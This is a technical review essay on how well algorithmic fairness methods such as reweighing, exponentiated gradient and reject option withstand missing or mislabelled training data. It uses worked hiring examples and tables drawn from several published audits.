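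The same problem affects one of the audit's main findings, that a logistic regression trained on the right data can often beat most fair methods trained on biased data. An employer with biased records would have to collect better data to train that regression. The finding is a good argument for spending money on data, but it doesn't show that the employer should drop the fairness method.

The tables allow a better comparison, between methods trained on equally biased data. In that comparison, five of the nine methods had a lower average EOD than plain logistic regression on every dataset: equalized odds post-processing, reject option, and the three that Sharma and colleagues call stable. The first two often had much higher error rates. On Bank, these were 0.227 and 0.394, against 0.116 for plain logistic regression, and reject option barely lowered EOD (0.118, against 0.120 without it).

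Grid search, prejudice remover and calibrated equalized odds remain poor choices on COMPAS whichever reference one uses. On average, all three were less accurate and less fair than a plain logistic regression trained on the same data.

Even without injected bias, fairness methods often produce classifiers that are both less accurate and more biased than the original. Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found this outcome in 34% of cases. A further 15% did worse than blind replacement. Chen and colleagues extended the test to 17 methods and found that 25% of cases were worse on both measures. A method that lands in the bad region of the audit's plots may therefore have been unreliable before any bias was injected, and the injected bias may explain only part of its poor performance.

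### Which settings the averages cover

The bias helps the disadvantaged group in 45 of the 100 combinations of β_pos and β_neg. In these, negatives go missing more often than positives, so the threshold for the group falls below 0.5 and a classifier becomes too lenient with it. Positives go missing more often in another 45, and both go missing at the same rate in the remaining 10. EOD ignores direction, so the tables combine errors against the group with errors in its favour and measure sensitivity to a distorted sample in general. An employer worried about overlooking qualified applicants would want the average over the 45 settings where positives go missing more often, which the published tables don't give.

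Most of the settings are also fairly mild. In 60 of the 100 combinations, neither label survives more than twice as often as the other, so the bar for a classifier that can identify the group stays between one third and two thirds. It reaches 0.8 or more in only 10. A method could fail badly in all 10 and still have a respectable average. The standard deviation would show some of this variation, and the audit's heatmaps, with one cell per combination, show more.

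Sharma and colleagues never injected missing people and wrong labels together, although Blum and Stangl's model includes both and real hiring records could easily have both. The combination does more damage than either fault alone. The bar rises to 0.67 with β_pos = 0.5, to 0.71 with ν = 0.3, and to 0.83 with both. The audit therefore doesn't show whether exponentiated gradient or adaptive reweighing would remain stable when both faults are present.

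The choice of constraint adds to the uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues ran both methods with equalized odds, which in Blum and Stangl's model can recover from missing people but not, in general, from wrong labels. They therefore found more stability under label bias than the theory would suggest. Equal opportunity, which the theorem supports for both problems, might do better still, but they didn't test it.

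### Unequal starting points

A ranking of fairness methods can reflect their underlying classifiers instead. Prejudice remover is an example. On the synthetic data, its error rate was 0.022, compared with 0.075 for plain logistic regression. The discrimination penalty alone is unlikely to have removed 70% of the errors. The more likely explanation is that prejudice remover uses its own version of logistic regression, which happens to suit this dataset. It also had the lowest EOD of any method, at 0.022, but a model with so few errors has little room for unfairness. Running the same model without the penalty would isolate the penalty's effect.

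Changing the underlying classifier can also reverse a method's rank. On Bank, grid search had the highest average EOD of all the methods with logistic regression (0.255) and the lowest with an SVM (0.003). On Adult, the same change lowered its EOD from 0.169 to 0.051 but raised its error rate from 0.156 to 0.208. The results for exponentiated gradient and reweighing barely changed on Adult, so their good performance is less likely to depend on the choice of classifier, at least between these two rather similar ones.

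Results also depend on the settings. *Different Horses for Different Courses*, a comparison of fairness methods, argues that testing them all in the same set-up can unfairly favour some, because they respond differently to tuning, random seeds and the choice of features. Sharma and colleagues left out some of the toolkit's methods, partly for lack of computing resources and partly because those methods were extremely sensitive to tuning. This understandable choice probably removed some of the least stable methods from their test of stability.

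### How much of the movement is noise

Two classifiers trained in the same way on slightly different samples will disagree about some people. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures this with "self-consistency", the probability that two such classifiers give the same person the same prediction. A value of 1 means they always agree, and 0.5 means the prediction is effectively random.

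Across 101 random forests trained on resampled versions of COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, the value at which the classifiers split about 82 to 18. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5. On Adult, most people were above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most benchmark datasets are close to fair once one accounts for this arbitrariness, even before anyone applies a fairness method. If so, the unfairness of the audit's reference classifier may itself be partly noise, and a method could move past that reference level without any real change. This objection is weaker for the results under heavy injected bias, because removing 90% of one group's positives distorts the data, and the rise in EOD that follows is not due to sampling noise.

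The audit's five repetitions reduce noise but don't remove it. If the EODs from repeated runs of a method at one level of bias had a standard deviation of 0.05, averages of five runs would still have a standard deviation of about 0.022 across levels, even if the bias had no effect. That is as large as exponentiated gradient's spread on COMPAS, so any effect of the bias on the methods with small standard deviations in the table must be small. Small differences between these stable methods are also unreliable.

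All five repetitions use the same split into training and test data, so they don't show how much the results depend on which people are in the test set. This is a serious limitation for Credit. If its test set has 300 people, of whom a third are women and 70% of those women are good risks, the women's true positive rate is based on about 70 people. A rate of 0.9 estimated from that many people has a standard error of about 0.036. The three stable methods have average EODs of 0.018, 0.023 and 0.027 on Credit, and these differences are too small to rank the methods.

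A group's error rate can also be stable while predictions for individual members are not. Cooper and colleagues found only small gaps between the racial groups' error rates on COMPAS, even though many individual predictions were arbitrary. Exponentiated gradient adds more randomness because it picks among several classifiers by chance. Two applicants with identical features can therefore get different answers while the group's true positive rate hardly moves. An employer might accept that to get a lower EOD, but a rejected applicant would have reason to object.

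### Do other comparisons agree?

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), cited by Sharma and colleagues, report the closest matching result. They compared fair classifiers when the records of group membership were wrong, and also found reweighing and exponentiated gradient stable. Wrong group records distort the data differently from missing or mislabelled people, so the agreement suggests that these two methods are generally robust, and not only under Blum and Stangl's model.

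Reweighing also did well in Chen and colleagues' study, which used datasets with no injected bias. It gave a good trade-off between accuracy and fairness, or improved both, in 77% of cases, more than any other method. It made both worse in 12%. One version of calibrated equalized odds made both worse in 68% of cases, which fits its poor results in the audit. The study didn't include exponentiated gradient.

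But Chen and colleagues also found that the regions depend heavily on the metrics used. The version of reject option that aims at equal acceptance rates was worse than the original classifier on both accuracy and statistical parity difference in 1.3% of cases, but this rose to 22.6% when they measured unfairness by the average gap in true and false positive rates. The method that most often had the best trade-off did so in only 30% of scenarios.

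A newer and broader comparison casts more doubt on rankings of methods. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and group, with five random seeds each. No method was consistently best, and rankings varied considerably across combinations. Many of the methods' effects were tiny, at most 0.01 compared with plain logistic regression.

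Simson and colleagues then trained models to predict, from a dataset's characteristics, how well each method would do on it. For equalized odds, one of the most useful characteristics was how easily the other features reveal a person's group, which fits the earlier evidence on proxies. Five datasets cover only a few of the possible values of this characteristic.

Grid search was among the methods that tended to rank well in this comparison, but it did poorly in the audit. Both results can be right, because Simson and colleagues didn't inject any bias, and a method that does well on ordinary data may still be fragile. Their seven methods didn't include the three most stable in the audit (reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient), so those three haven't yet been tested on that many datasets.

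## Why do some methods hold steady and others not?

The steadier methods in the audit by Sharma and colleagues all give the remaining members of a subgroup more influence on training as others go missing, which cancels much of the bias. The less steady ones either set the strength of this correction poorly or apply it after the classifier has already learned from the biased data. This explanation comes mostly from working through the algorithms. Sharma and colleagues proved theorems only for reweighing, and these theorems are too loose to explain the observed stability.

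### Reweighing

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published reweighing in 2012. It calculates one weight for each combination of group and label, then trains an ordinary classifier on the weighted data. With y for the label and s for the group,

weight = P(y)P(s) / P(y, s).

The top is the share of the data that the combination would have if label and group were unrelated, and the bottom is its actual share. Suppose the employer has 3,000 advantaged and 1,000 disadvantaged applicants, 40% of each group qualified, and β_pos is 0.5:

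| | People in the data | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, qualified | 1,200 | 0.92 | 1,105 |
| Advantaged, unqualified | 1,800 | 1.05 | 1,895 |
| Disadvantaged, qualified | 200 | 1.47 | 295 |
| Disadvantaged, unqualified | 600 | 0.84 | 505 |

Of the 3,800 people in the data, 1,400 are qualified and 800 are disadvantaged. If qualification and group were unrelated, about 295 people would be both. Only 200 are, so each of them gets a weight of 295/200 = 1.47. After weighting, 36.8% of each group is qualified. The cutoff for disadvantaged applicants falls from 0.67 to 0.53, and the cutoff for advantaged applicants rises from 0.5 to 0.53.

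Blum and Stangl analyse a simpler version that multiplies only the disadvantaged group's positives, by the factor that makes the two groups' shares of positives equal. Here the factor is 2, which exactly makes up for the 200 missing people. Their proof for the case of wrong labels shows that the factor doesn't need to be precise. With δ = 0.2, ν = 0.4 and a base rate of 40%, their formula gives 2.11, but any factor between 1.08 and 7.33 would lead to the right decisions.

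The weights also explain why removing more people has so little effect. With β_pos = 0.1, only 40 of the 400 qualified disadvantaged applicants remain. Their share of the total weight falls from 10% to 1.1% in unweighted training, but only to 6.0% with reweighing, and it would stay above 5.5% as long as at least one of them remained. The classifier therefore trains on nearly the same weighted data at every level of bias. However, training is noisier because each of the 40 people counts about 5.5 times.

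A stable classifier can still be wrong. Suppose the data are accurate and only 20% of disadvantaged applicants are qualified. The counts are the same as with a base rate of 40% and ν = 0.5, so reweighing assigns the same weights. If label bias caused the low count, the weights lower the group's bar from 1 to 0.63, which is a large improvement. If the difference is real, they lower it from 0.5 to 0.32, and the employer interviews people with a one-in-three chance of being qualified.

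Reweighing also includes no check on what the trained classifier does. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) found that reweighing gave a good error rate for its level of fairness but often left large gaps in acceptance rates between groups. This is consistent with the audit's COMPAS results, where reweighing barely reduced the EOD.

### What the reweighing theorems prove

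Sharma and colleagues' two theorems cover data that is missing either qualified or unqualified disadvantaged people, but not both. In these theorems, α is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest, before any bias. For the employer, α is 400/1,800, or about 0.22.

Their first theorem says that a classifier's reweighed error on the biased data is always between α²/4 and 4/α times its true error. The second follows from this. Given unlimited data, the classifier that reweighing produces has a true error rate of at most

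(16/α³) × the error rate of the Bayes optimal classifier.

The multiplier doesn't depend on how many people are missing, so Sharma and colleagues offer it as a justification for the observed stability. But α can't exceed 1, so the multiplier is at least 16. If the lowest possible error is 7%, the theorem's upper limit is at least 112%, which rules out nothing. This looseness comes from the proof. When all four combinations are the same size and nobody is missing, every weight is 1 and reweighing is just ordinary training, but the theorem still allows 16 times the lowest possible error.

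Real datasets are less balanced. For the employer, the multiplier is about 1,460. In Adult, the smallest combination of sex and income is women earning above $50,000 and the largest is men earning $50,000 or less, which makes α about 0.078 and the multiplier about 34,000. The bound would be informative only if the best classifier made fewer than one mistake per 34,000 people, and plain logistic regression makes more than 5,000 mistakes per 34,000.

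Limited data adds a term that shrinks as the sample grows. For the employer with β_pos = 0.5, reducing this term to five percentage points with 95% confidence would take more than six billion training examples.

The same argument gives a much tighter bound with the employer's actual numbers. With β_pos = 0.1, the reweighed error of any classifier is between 0.60 and 1.21 times its true error, so with unlimited data, reweighing at most doubles the lowest possible error rate. The idea behind the theorems is therefore sound, and their bounds are weak mostly because a single formula has to cover every possible dataset.

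Even tight versions of the theorems would leave much of the audit unexplained. They limit how high the error rate can go, but it could still vary a lot within that limit as the bias changes. They don't limit the EOD. They also don't cover wrong labels, because the proof assumes that people with a given group and label have the same mix of features before and after the bias. Mislabelling breaks this assumption by putting qualified people among those labelled unqualified.

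### When the two faults cancel in the totals

Reweighing uses only the totals for each group and label, so it fails when missing people and wrong labels together leave those totals looking normal. Blum and Stangl give an example with no noise, in which a quarter of each group is qualified. Of 1,000 disadvantaged people, 250 are qualified. With β_neg = 1/3, 500 of the 750 unqualified people go missing, and with ν = 1/2, 125 of the qualified people are labelled unqualified. Of the 500 people who remain, 125 are labelled qualified, which is still a quarter.

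The data now has 500 disadvantaged people, and 125 of them (25%) are labelled qualified. The advantaged group has the same rate, so every weight is 1 and reweighing changes nothing. But half of the strong applicants have the wrong label, so accepting them all produces as many apparent mistakes as rejecting them all.

Slightly worse bias breaks the tie, and training on the reweighed data then rejects the whole disadvantaged group. With β_neg = 0.2 and ν = 0.6, the data has 400 disadvantaged people, of whom 100 are labelled qualified. That share is still 25%, but 150 of the 250 strong applicants are now mislabelled. Equal opportunity would recover the right classifier here as long as the disadvantaged group was less than 83% of the population. The audit couldn't have revealed this weakness in reweighing because it never combined the two faults.

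### Adaptive reweighing

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, proposed a method that does check the classifier and keeps adjusting the weights until it is fair. For equal opportunity it works as follows:

1. Give everyone the same weight and train a classifier.
2. Measure how far the group's true positive rate is from the overall rate.
3. If the group's rate is too low, raise a number λ (initially 0) in proportion to the shortfall.
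4. Give the group's positives a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its negatives a weight of 1/(1 + e^λ).
5. Retrain, and repeat from step 2.

If half of the group's positives are missing, the right λ is about 0.69, which gives positives a weight of 0.67 and negatives a weight of 0.33. This two-to-one ratio cancels the bias. For equalized odds, which Sharma and colleagues used in the audit, the method keeps separate coefficients for positives and negatives.

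Jiang and Nachum derive the weights by assuming that the true labels are fair and that a biased labeller stays as close to them as possible while introducing a certain amount of unfairness. When fairness means demographic parity, this implies that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label, q/(1 − q), by the same factor for everyone in a group.

Although the paper is about label bias, this assumption fits missing people better. Removing positives with β_pos = 0.5 halves the odds for everyone in the group. Flipping half of the positive labels divides the odds by 3 for someone with q = 0.5 and by 11 for someone with q = 0.9, so no single weight can restore both. Multiplying the odds by 3 does return the decision threshold to q = 0.5, so the classifier can make the right decisions even though its probabilities are wrong.

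Jiang and Nachum prove that, under their assumption, training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. They also prove that the trained classifier approaches the truth as the data grows. Neither result shows that the five steps find the right λ. The guaranteed rate is also very slow. With ten features, halving the error bound takes about 17 million times as much data.

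Their most direct test used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They changed the label of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and measured accuracy against the correct labels. Ordinary training reached 88.2%, their method 96.2%, and training on the correct labels 97.9%. But they gave the method the proportion of images that should be 2s, which was 10%. An employer with biased records wouldn't know what proportion of applicants were qualified.

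### Exponentiated gradient

Agarwal and colleagues treat fair training as a game between two players. The learner picks a classifier with few mistakes, and an opponent sets a price for each kind of unfairness. Each round has three steps:

1. Convert the current prices into a cost of accepting or rejecting each person, based on their group and recorded label.
2. Train an ordinary classifier to minimise the total cost.
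3. Measure its unfairness, and raise the price of any violation.

The penalty weights grow exponentially with the accumulated violations, which gives the method its name. The final model is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and the program picks one of them at random for each applicant.

The cost formula makes a correction similar to reweighing's by dividing the fairness penalty by the share of the data that has the person's group and label. If β_pos falls from 1 to 0.1, qualified disadvantaged applicants fall from 10% to 1.1% of the data. For a given penalty, the adjustment for each remaining applicant is then about nine times larger, so their combined influence on the classifier stays the same.

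Biased data affects both the errors the method counts and the rates it measures. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method's error rate comes within a margin of the lowest the constraint permits, and that this margin shrinks as the data grows. The margin for fairness depends on the size of each subgroup, so losing 90% of the qualified disadvantaged applicants makes it roughly three times wider.

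This guarantee covers the distribution that produced the training data, so if the data is biased, it guarantees fairness on the biased distribution. The recovery theorem links that guarantee to actual applicants, at least for equal opportunity in Blum and Stangl's model. This is probably the best available explanation of the method's stability, but it doesn't prove stability on the audit's datasets, which don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Sharma and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of both exponentiated gradient and adaptive reweighing to future work.

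The method's penalties may raise a legal problem. If the constraint is strong enough, the method can penalize accepting someone labelled "qualified" more than rejecting them, so the classifier in effect trains on a changed label. Jiang and Nachum, whose own method changes only the weights of the training examples, warn that courts could treat this as training on falsified data.

### Does randomness help?

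Grid search penalizes errors in the same way as exponentiated gradient, but it tries a fixed list of penalty weights and keeps a single classifier rather than randomizing among several. Grid search was unstable in the audit, which led Sharma and colleagues to suggest that randomness might help when the data is biased.

Exponentiated gradient may be more stable than grid search because it can mix classifiers, while grid search has to choose one. Suppose one classifier accepts 80% of qualified advantaged applicants and 70% of qualified disadvantaged ones, while another accepts 75% and 85%. Using each for half of the applicants gives both groups a rate of 77.5%. Grid search has an EOD of 0.1 whichever classifier it chooses, and a small change in the training data can switch its choice. Exponentiated gradient can respond to such a change by adjusting the mixture slightly.

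But Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments, which had no injected bias, suggest that grid search's lack of randomness may not be the problem. Grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest unfairness on the training data, yet it performed almost exactly as well as exponentiated gradient on the test data. Agarwal and colleagues also mention that a grid search for equalized odds can produce the same weights as reweighing, which was fairly stable without any randomness. The problem may instead be how grid search chooses among its candidate classifiers. It compares their error rates and unfairness on the biased data, and the set of fairness penalties it tries may be too coarse to include a good one.

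The idea that randomness improves stability is therefore still a conjecture. One test would be to run grid search with a much finer set of weights on the fairness constraints. Another would be to check whether the most common classifier in exponentiated gradient's mixture is less stable than the whole mixture.

Users of both methods also choose how much unfairness to allow. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on fairness methods, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the chosen limit, because the constraint compares each group with the overall average.

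### A penalty of fixed strength

Prejudice remover, which Kamishima and colleagues introduced in 2012, penalizes the mutual information between prediction and group, a measure of how much you can learn about one from the other. The penalty is zero when the groups have equal acceptance rates, so the method aims at demographic parity. Like a parity constraint, it can overshoot when qualified people are missing from the training data.

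Prejudice remover also has the user set the strength of the penalty in advance, while exponentiated gradient raises its Lagrange multipliers until the gap closes. Suppose q varies smoothly and has the same distribution in both groups, with r = 0.25 and a base rate of 40%. By the formulas in the recovery theorem, closing the gap in true positive rates then requires a multiplier of 0.04 when β_pos is 0.5 and 0.07 when it is 0.1. A multiplier fixed at 0.05 would be enough for the milder bias but would leave a gap under the stronger one. Prejudice remover penalises a different quantity, so these numbers are only an illustration.

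### Adjusting a classifier that has already learned the bias

Reject option and equalized-odds post-processing both start from a trained classifier. Reject option, published in 2012 by Kamiran, Karim and Zhang, changes only uncertain decisions, those with scores in a band around 0.5. Within that band, it accepts everyone in the disadvantaged group and rejects everyone in the advantaged group. A wider band makes a larger correction.

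Bias lowers the disadvantaged group's scores, which pushes good applicants out of the band. With β_pos = 0.1, a disadvantaged applicant with an 80% chance of being qualified (q = 0.8) scores only 0.29. To include that applicant, the band must run from 0.29 to 0.71, but a band that wide also rejects advantaged applicants with a 70% chance of being qualified.

The next table compares the bars that different methods would set for the employer. It assumes unlimited data, a q that varies smoothly and has the same distribution in both groups, and a reject option band just wide enough to equalise true positive rates. Adaptive reweighing is set to equal opportunity and adjusts only the disadvantaged group's weights. Each cell gives the advantaged group's bar, then the disadvantaged group's. The ideal is 0.50 for both.

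| Method | β_pos = 0.1 | ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.50 and 0.91 | 0.50 and 1.00 |
| Reweighing | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0.55 and 0.63 |
| Adaptive reweighing | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Exponentiated gradient with equal opportunity | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Reject option | 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.67 and 0.67 |

Reject option treats the groups equally but is much too strict with both, which would produce the low EOD and high error rate it showed on COMPAS. A version that could also move the centre of the band might avoid the high error rate. When people are missing from the training data, reweighing and the equal opportunity constraint set exactly the same threshold, even though they work quite differently. Under label bias, reweighing leaves a gap because mislabelled people remain among the negatives.

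The audit's version of equalized-odds post-processing, a method from Hardt and colleagues, changes decisions at random. Suppose missing data has made the employer's classifier so strict that the disadvantaged group's true and false positive rates are 0.3 and 0.02, compared with 0.8 and 0.1 for the advantaged group. The method uses only the classifier's accept or reject decisions, so it can't identify the strong applicants among the disadvantaged people who were rejected. Accepting some of them at random would mostly add unqualified people. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is to randomly reject most of the advantaged applicants the classifier accepted. Both groups then have rates of about 0.31 and 0.04, and the overall error rate rises from 18% to 30%.

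Setting cut-offs on scores would do less damage. In Blum and Stangl's model, bias doesn't change how members of a group rank against each other, so a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group would accept the strongest of its rejected members first. Agarwal and colleagues tested a score-based method without injected bias. It removed nearly all the unfairness, but sometimes had a higher error rate than exponentiated gradient. It also requires each applicant's group when making decisions, which exponentiated gradient doesn't.

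### Methods built for label bias

The methods above use one or two weights for a whole subgroup, so a correctly labelled person and a mislabelled one get the same weight. Newer methods use outside information about which labels are right to try to tell the two apart.

Fair-BADS, from *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, learns a weight for each training example. It relies on a small, clean dataset in which group membership has not affected the labels. The method trains several versions of the model for each group and favours examples that help the model predict the clean labels. It also pulls the groups' models and weights towards a common centre so that the largest group doesn't dominate.

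The researchers tested it on three sets of face photographs and averaged three runs on each. The classifiers predicted gender, and the researchers defined the groups by race or, in LFW-A, by heavy makeup. The table compares ordinary training with the variant they say has the best overall trade-off.

| Dataset and label bias | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Fair-BADS | EOD, ordinary | EOD, Fair-BADS |
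|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 0.2 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 0.088 | 0.116 |
| UTKFace, 0.4 | 77.0% | 78.7% | 0.291 | 0.309 |
| LFW-A, 0.2 | 88.4% | 90.2% | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| LFW-A, 0.4 | 82.1% | 85.9% | 0.192 | 0.052 |
| FairFace, 0.2 | 71.6% | 71.8% | 0.198 | 0.165 |
| FairFace, 0.4 | 65.6% | 66.2% | 0.402 | 0.350 |

Fair-BADS was more accurate than ordinary training in all six cases, though often only slightly. On LFW-A, its EOD held steady while that of ordinary training more than quadrupled. On the other two datasets, Fair-BADS's EOD more than doubled as the bias rose from 0.2 to 0.4, so a method designed for label bias isn't necessarily stable under it. Ordinary training also had no access to the clean dataset, but an earlier method, BADS, did. On LFW-A with a bias of 0.4, BADS reached 83.4% accuracy and an EOD of 0.122, so some of Fair-BADS's improvement there comes from the clean data and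 some from aligning the groups.

When no clean data is available, Fair-BADS can use the predictions of CLIP, a general model trained on images and text from other sources. On LFW-A with a bias of 0.4, this gave an accuracy of 84.7% and an EOD of 0.095, both still better than with ordinary training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, use no clean data. At each training step, their method keeps only a tenth of the available examples, favouring those that the current model gets wrong but whose labels CLIP rates as plausible. This tends to exclude mislabelled examples because CLIP, like the current model, rates their labels as implausible. The method also includes a correction intended to remove CLIP's own bias between groups.

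They flipped labels in both directions, unlike Blum and Stangl. As the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 88.7% on a version of LFW and from 86.5% to 85.2% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. With training on randomly chosen examples, accuracy on LFW fell from 89.0% to 79.8%. Fairness was less steady, as the EOD rose from 0.01 to 0.14 on LFW and was high at both levels on CelebA (0.38 and 0.35).

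Both methods are harder to apply to hiring. A general image model can check whether a photograph matches its label without being trained on the biased data. An employer would need a similarly independent way to assess who is qualified, and a model trained on other employers' decisions might reproduce their biases.

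## Which does more damage, missing people or wrong labels?

Ceccon and colleagues injected both faults into the same datasets and found that wrong labels did far more damage than missing people. They tested ordinary classifiers with no fairness constraint, so their results show how much harm each fault does without any mitigation, but not how well a fairness-constrained classifier would perform with the same faults.

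Five of the seven datasets are tables. Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data also appear in the audit by Sharma and colleagues. Crime covers American communities, with little violent crime as the positive label, and Folktables contains census survey data for predicting who has a job. The other two are NIH chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs. Ceccon and colleagues either removed a random share of the disadvantaged group or relabelled a share of its positives as negatives. They left group membership out of the classifier's inputs, trained every model ten times, and scored it on a clean test set.

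The table gives the average EOD for logistic regression on the records and for neural networks on the images. Proxy strength is the AUC of a model that predicts a person's group from the other features.

| Dataset and group | Proxy strength | No bias | 80% of group removed | Group absent | 20% of positives mislabelled | 80% of positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
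| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| German, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| NIH, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

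On the Adult dataset, removing 80% of the women raised the EOD only from 0.08 to 0.09. Removing every woman raised it to 0.21, as did mislabelling one in five high-earning women.

### Why removing people changed so little

Removing people uniformly from a group leaves its bar unchanged, but mislabelling 20% of its positives raises the bar as much as removing 40% of its positives and none of its negatives. This study didn't test removing only positives. Its results therefore show that losing people uniformly does little harm, but not what happens when an employer's records mostly lack qualified people.

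Plenty of women also remained in the training data. Adult has about 45,000 people, 32% of them women, and 80% of the dataset went into training. Removing four fifths of the women from the training set left roughly 2,300, about 260 of them with high incomes. Because the classifier had no column for sex, it learned most of its rule from men's records, and that rule evidently worked well enough for women.

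That stopped working when no women were left in the training data. The true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.41, while men's stayed at about 0.62. One likely reason is that Adult has a column for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". A classifier trained only on men can learn that husbands often earn a lot, but it learns little or nothing about wives.

In two cases, removing the group narrowed the gap. Only 7% of the unmarried people in Adult have high incomes, compared with 45% of the married. With no unmarried people in the training data, the classifier didn't learn to score them lower, and their true positive rate rose from 0.29 to 0.37. The same thing seems to have happened on Crime, where 18% of the disadvantaged communities and 73% of the others are positives. A classifier that hasn't learned a difference in base rates can have a lower EOD, though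 it will usually classify more negatives as positive too.

The German results are too noisy to show much. The test set has about 100 people. Roughly 19 of them belong to the younger group, and 11 of those are good risks, so changing the prediction for one of the 11 changes the group's true positive rate by nine percentage points.

### How proxies turn wrong labels into a gap

Label bias makes a classifier stricter with the mislabelled group if it can infer who belongs to it, and stricter with everybody if it can't. The true positive rates in this table show both outcomes. In the biased data, every positive in the disadvantaged group is labelled negative.

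| Dataset | Advantaged group's rate, clean and biased | Disadvantaged group's rate, clean and biased | EOD, clean and biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.61 and 0.60 | 0.53 and 0.05 | 0.08 and 0.55 |
| NIH, sex | 0.46 and 0.52 | 0.44 and 0.03 | 0.01 and 0.48 |
| Folktables, race | 0.83 and 0.75 | 0.79 and 0.66 | 0.05 and 0.09 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.85 and 0.22 | 0.68 and 0.07 | 0.17 and 0.15 |

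The EOD on COMPAS stayed steady even though the classifier became much worse. A positive in this dataset is a defendant who doesn't reoffend, and the classifier now recognises only 22% of these defendants if they are white and 7% if they are Black. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 0.67 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. With an SVM, the classifier predicted that everybody would reoffend, which gave it a perfect EOD of 0.00.

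Folktables has equally weak proxies but lost far less, probably because its disadvantaged group is only 11% of the data. If a classifier can't identify the group at all and every positive in it has the wrong label, the bar for everyone becomes 0.5/(1 − r), assuming q(x) is the same in both groups. That gives 0.56 on Folktables. Ceccon and colleagues list Black defendants as 40% of COMPAS, which gives 0.83, and few defendants are that unlikely to reoffend. (ProPublica's original records contain more Black than white defendants, so the list may have the shares reversed. With r = 0.6, nobody could clear the bar, which would fit the SVM's result.)

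Stanley and colleagues saw a milder version of this in mammograms when they mislabelled positives in one of three random groups and used biased validation labels to choose the cut-off. The true positive rate fell from about 0.915 to about 0.83 in all three groups, and the rates differed by at most 0.002 between groups.

Proxy strength explains the pattern across datasets fairly well, but eight cases that differ in many ways are weak evidence of a cause. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter version of the study by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, reports a more direct test, which removed Adult's features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with sex. Going from 13 features to 5 cut proxy strength from 0.93 to 0.56, and label bias then raised the EOD much less. On Folktables, where proxy strength could fall only from 0.68 to 0.55, the change was smaller. These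 results cover only the EOD, however, so a smaller rise could mean that the harm had spread to both groups, as on COMPAS, rather than disappeared.

Strong proxies don't always protect the correctly labelled group either. In one set of chest X-rays where the model could easily recognise patients' sex, Jones and colleagues found that accuracy also fell for the sex whose labels they hadn't changed. They suspect the model learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer examples for each rule.

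### Is a group better off left out?

Ceccon and colleagues argue that when some of a group's labels are wrong, its members may do better if the training data leaves them out entirely. The table below uses their results to compare the two cases more fully than the EOD alone does. In each cell, the first figure is for training without the group, and the second is for training with the group included but 20% of its positives mislabelled.

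| Dataset and group | EOD | Disadvantaged group's true positive rate | Balanced accuracy, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables, race | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.78 and 0.77 | 0.73 and 0.73 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.16 and 0.21 | 0.72 and 0.55 | 0.67 and 0.68 |
| German, age | 0.06 and 0.10 | 0.85 and 0.78 | 0.65 and 0.68 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.11 and 0.16 | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.70 and 0.71 |
| Adult, sex | 0.21 and 0.21 | 0.41 and 0.40 | 0.76 and 0.76 |
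| Crime, race | 0.28 and 0.39 | 0.63 and 0.50 | 0.83 and 0.83 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.29 and 0.43 | 0.37 and 0.22 | 0.77 and 0.76 |
| NIH, sex | 0.06 and 0.09 | 0.39 and 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

Omitting the group never gave a higher EOD, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The only clear exception is marital status, where omission lowered the EOD by 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.06. About half of that improvement also appeared when all the labels were right, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. On Crime the difference was 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.17. An average over ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run, so there may well be a real tendency. But an employer trains only one classifier, and its result could easily go the other way.

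The paper's summary of these differences has two exceptions, COMPAS and NIH, where the EOD is 0.02 and 0.03 higher without the group. But in the separate results for each condition, shown in the table above, the EOD is 0.05 and 0.03 lower without the group. Those results should be enough to calculate the difference, because the labels of people who aren't in the data can't affect training. The evidence for omission is thus slightly more consistent than Ceccon and colleagues make it look.

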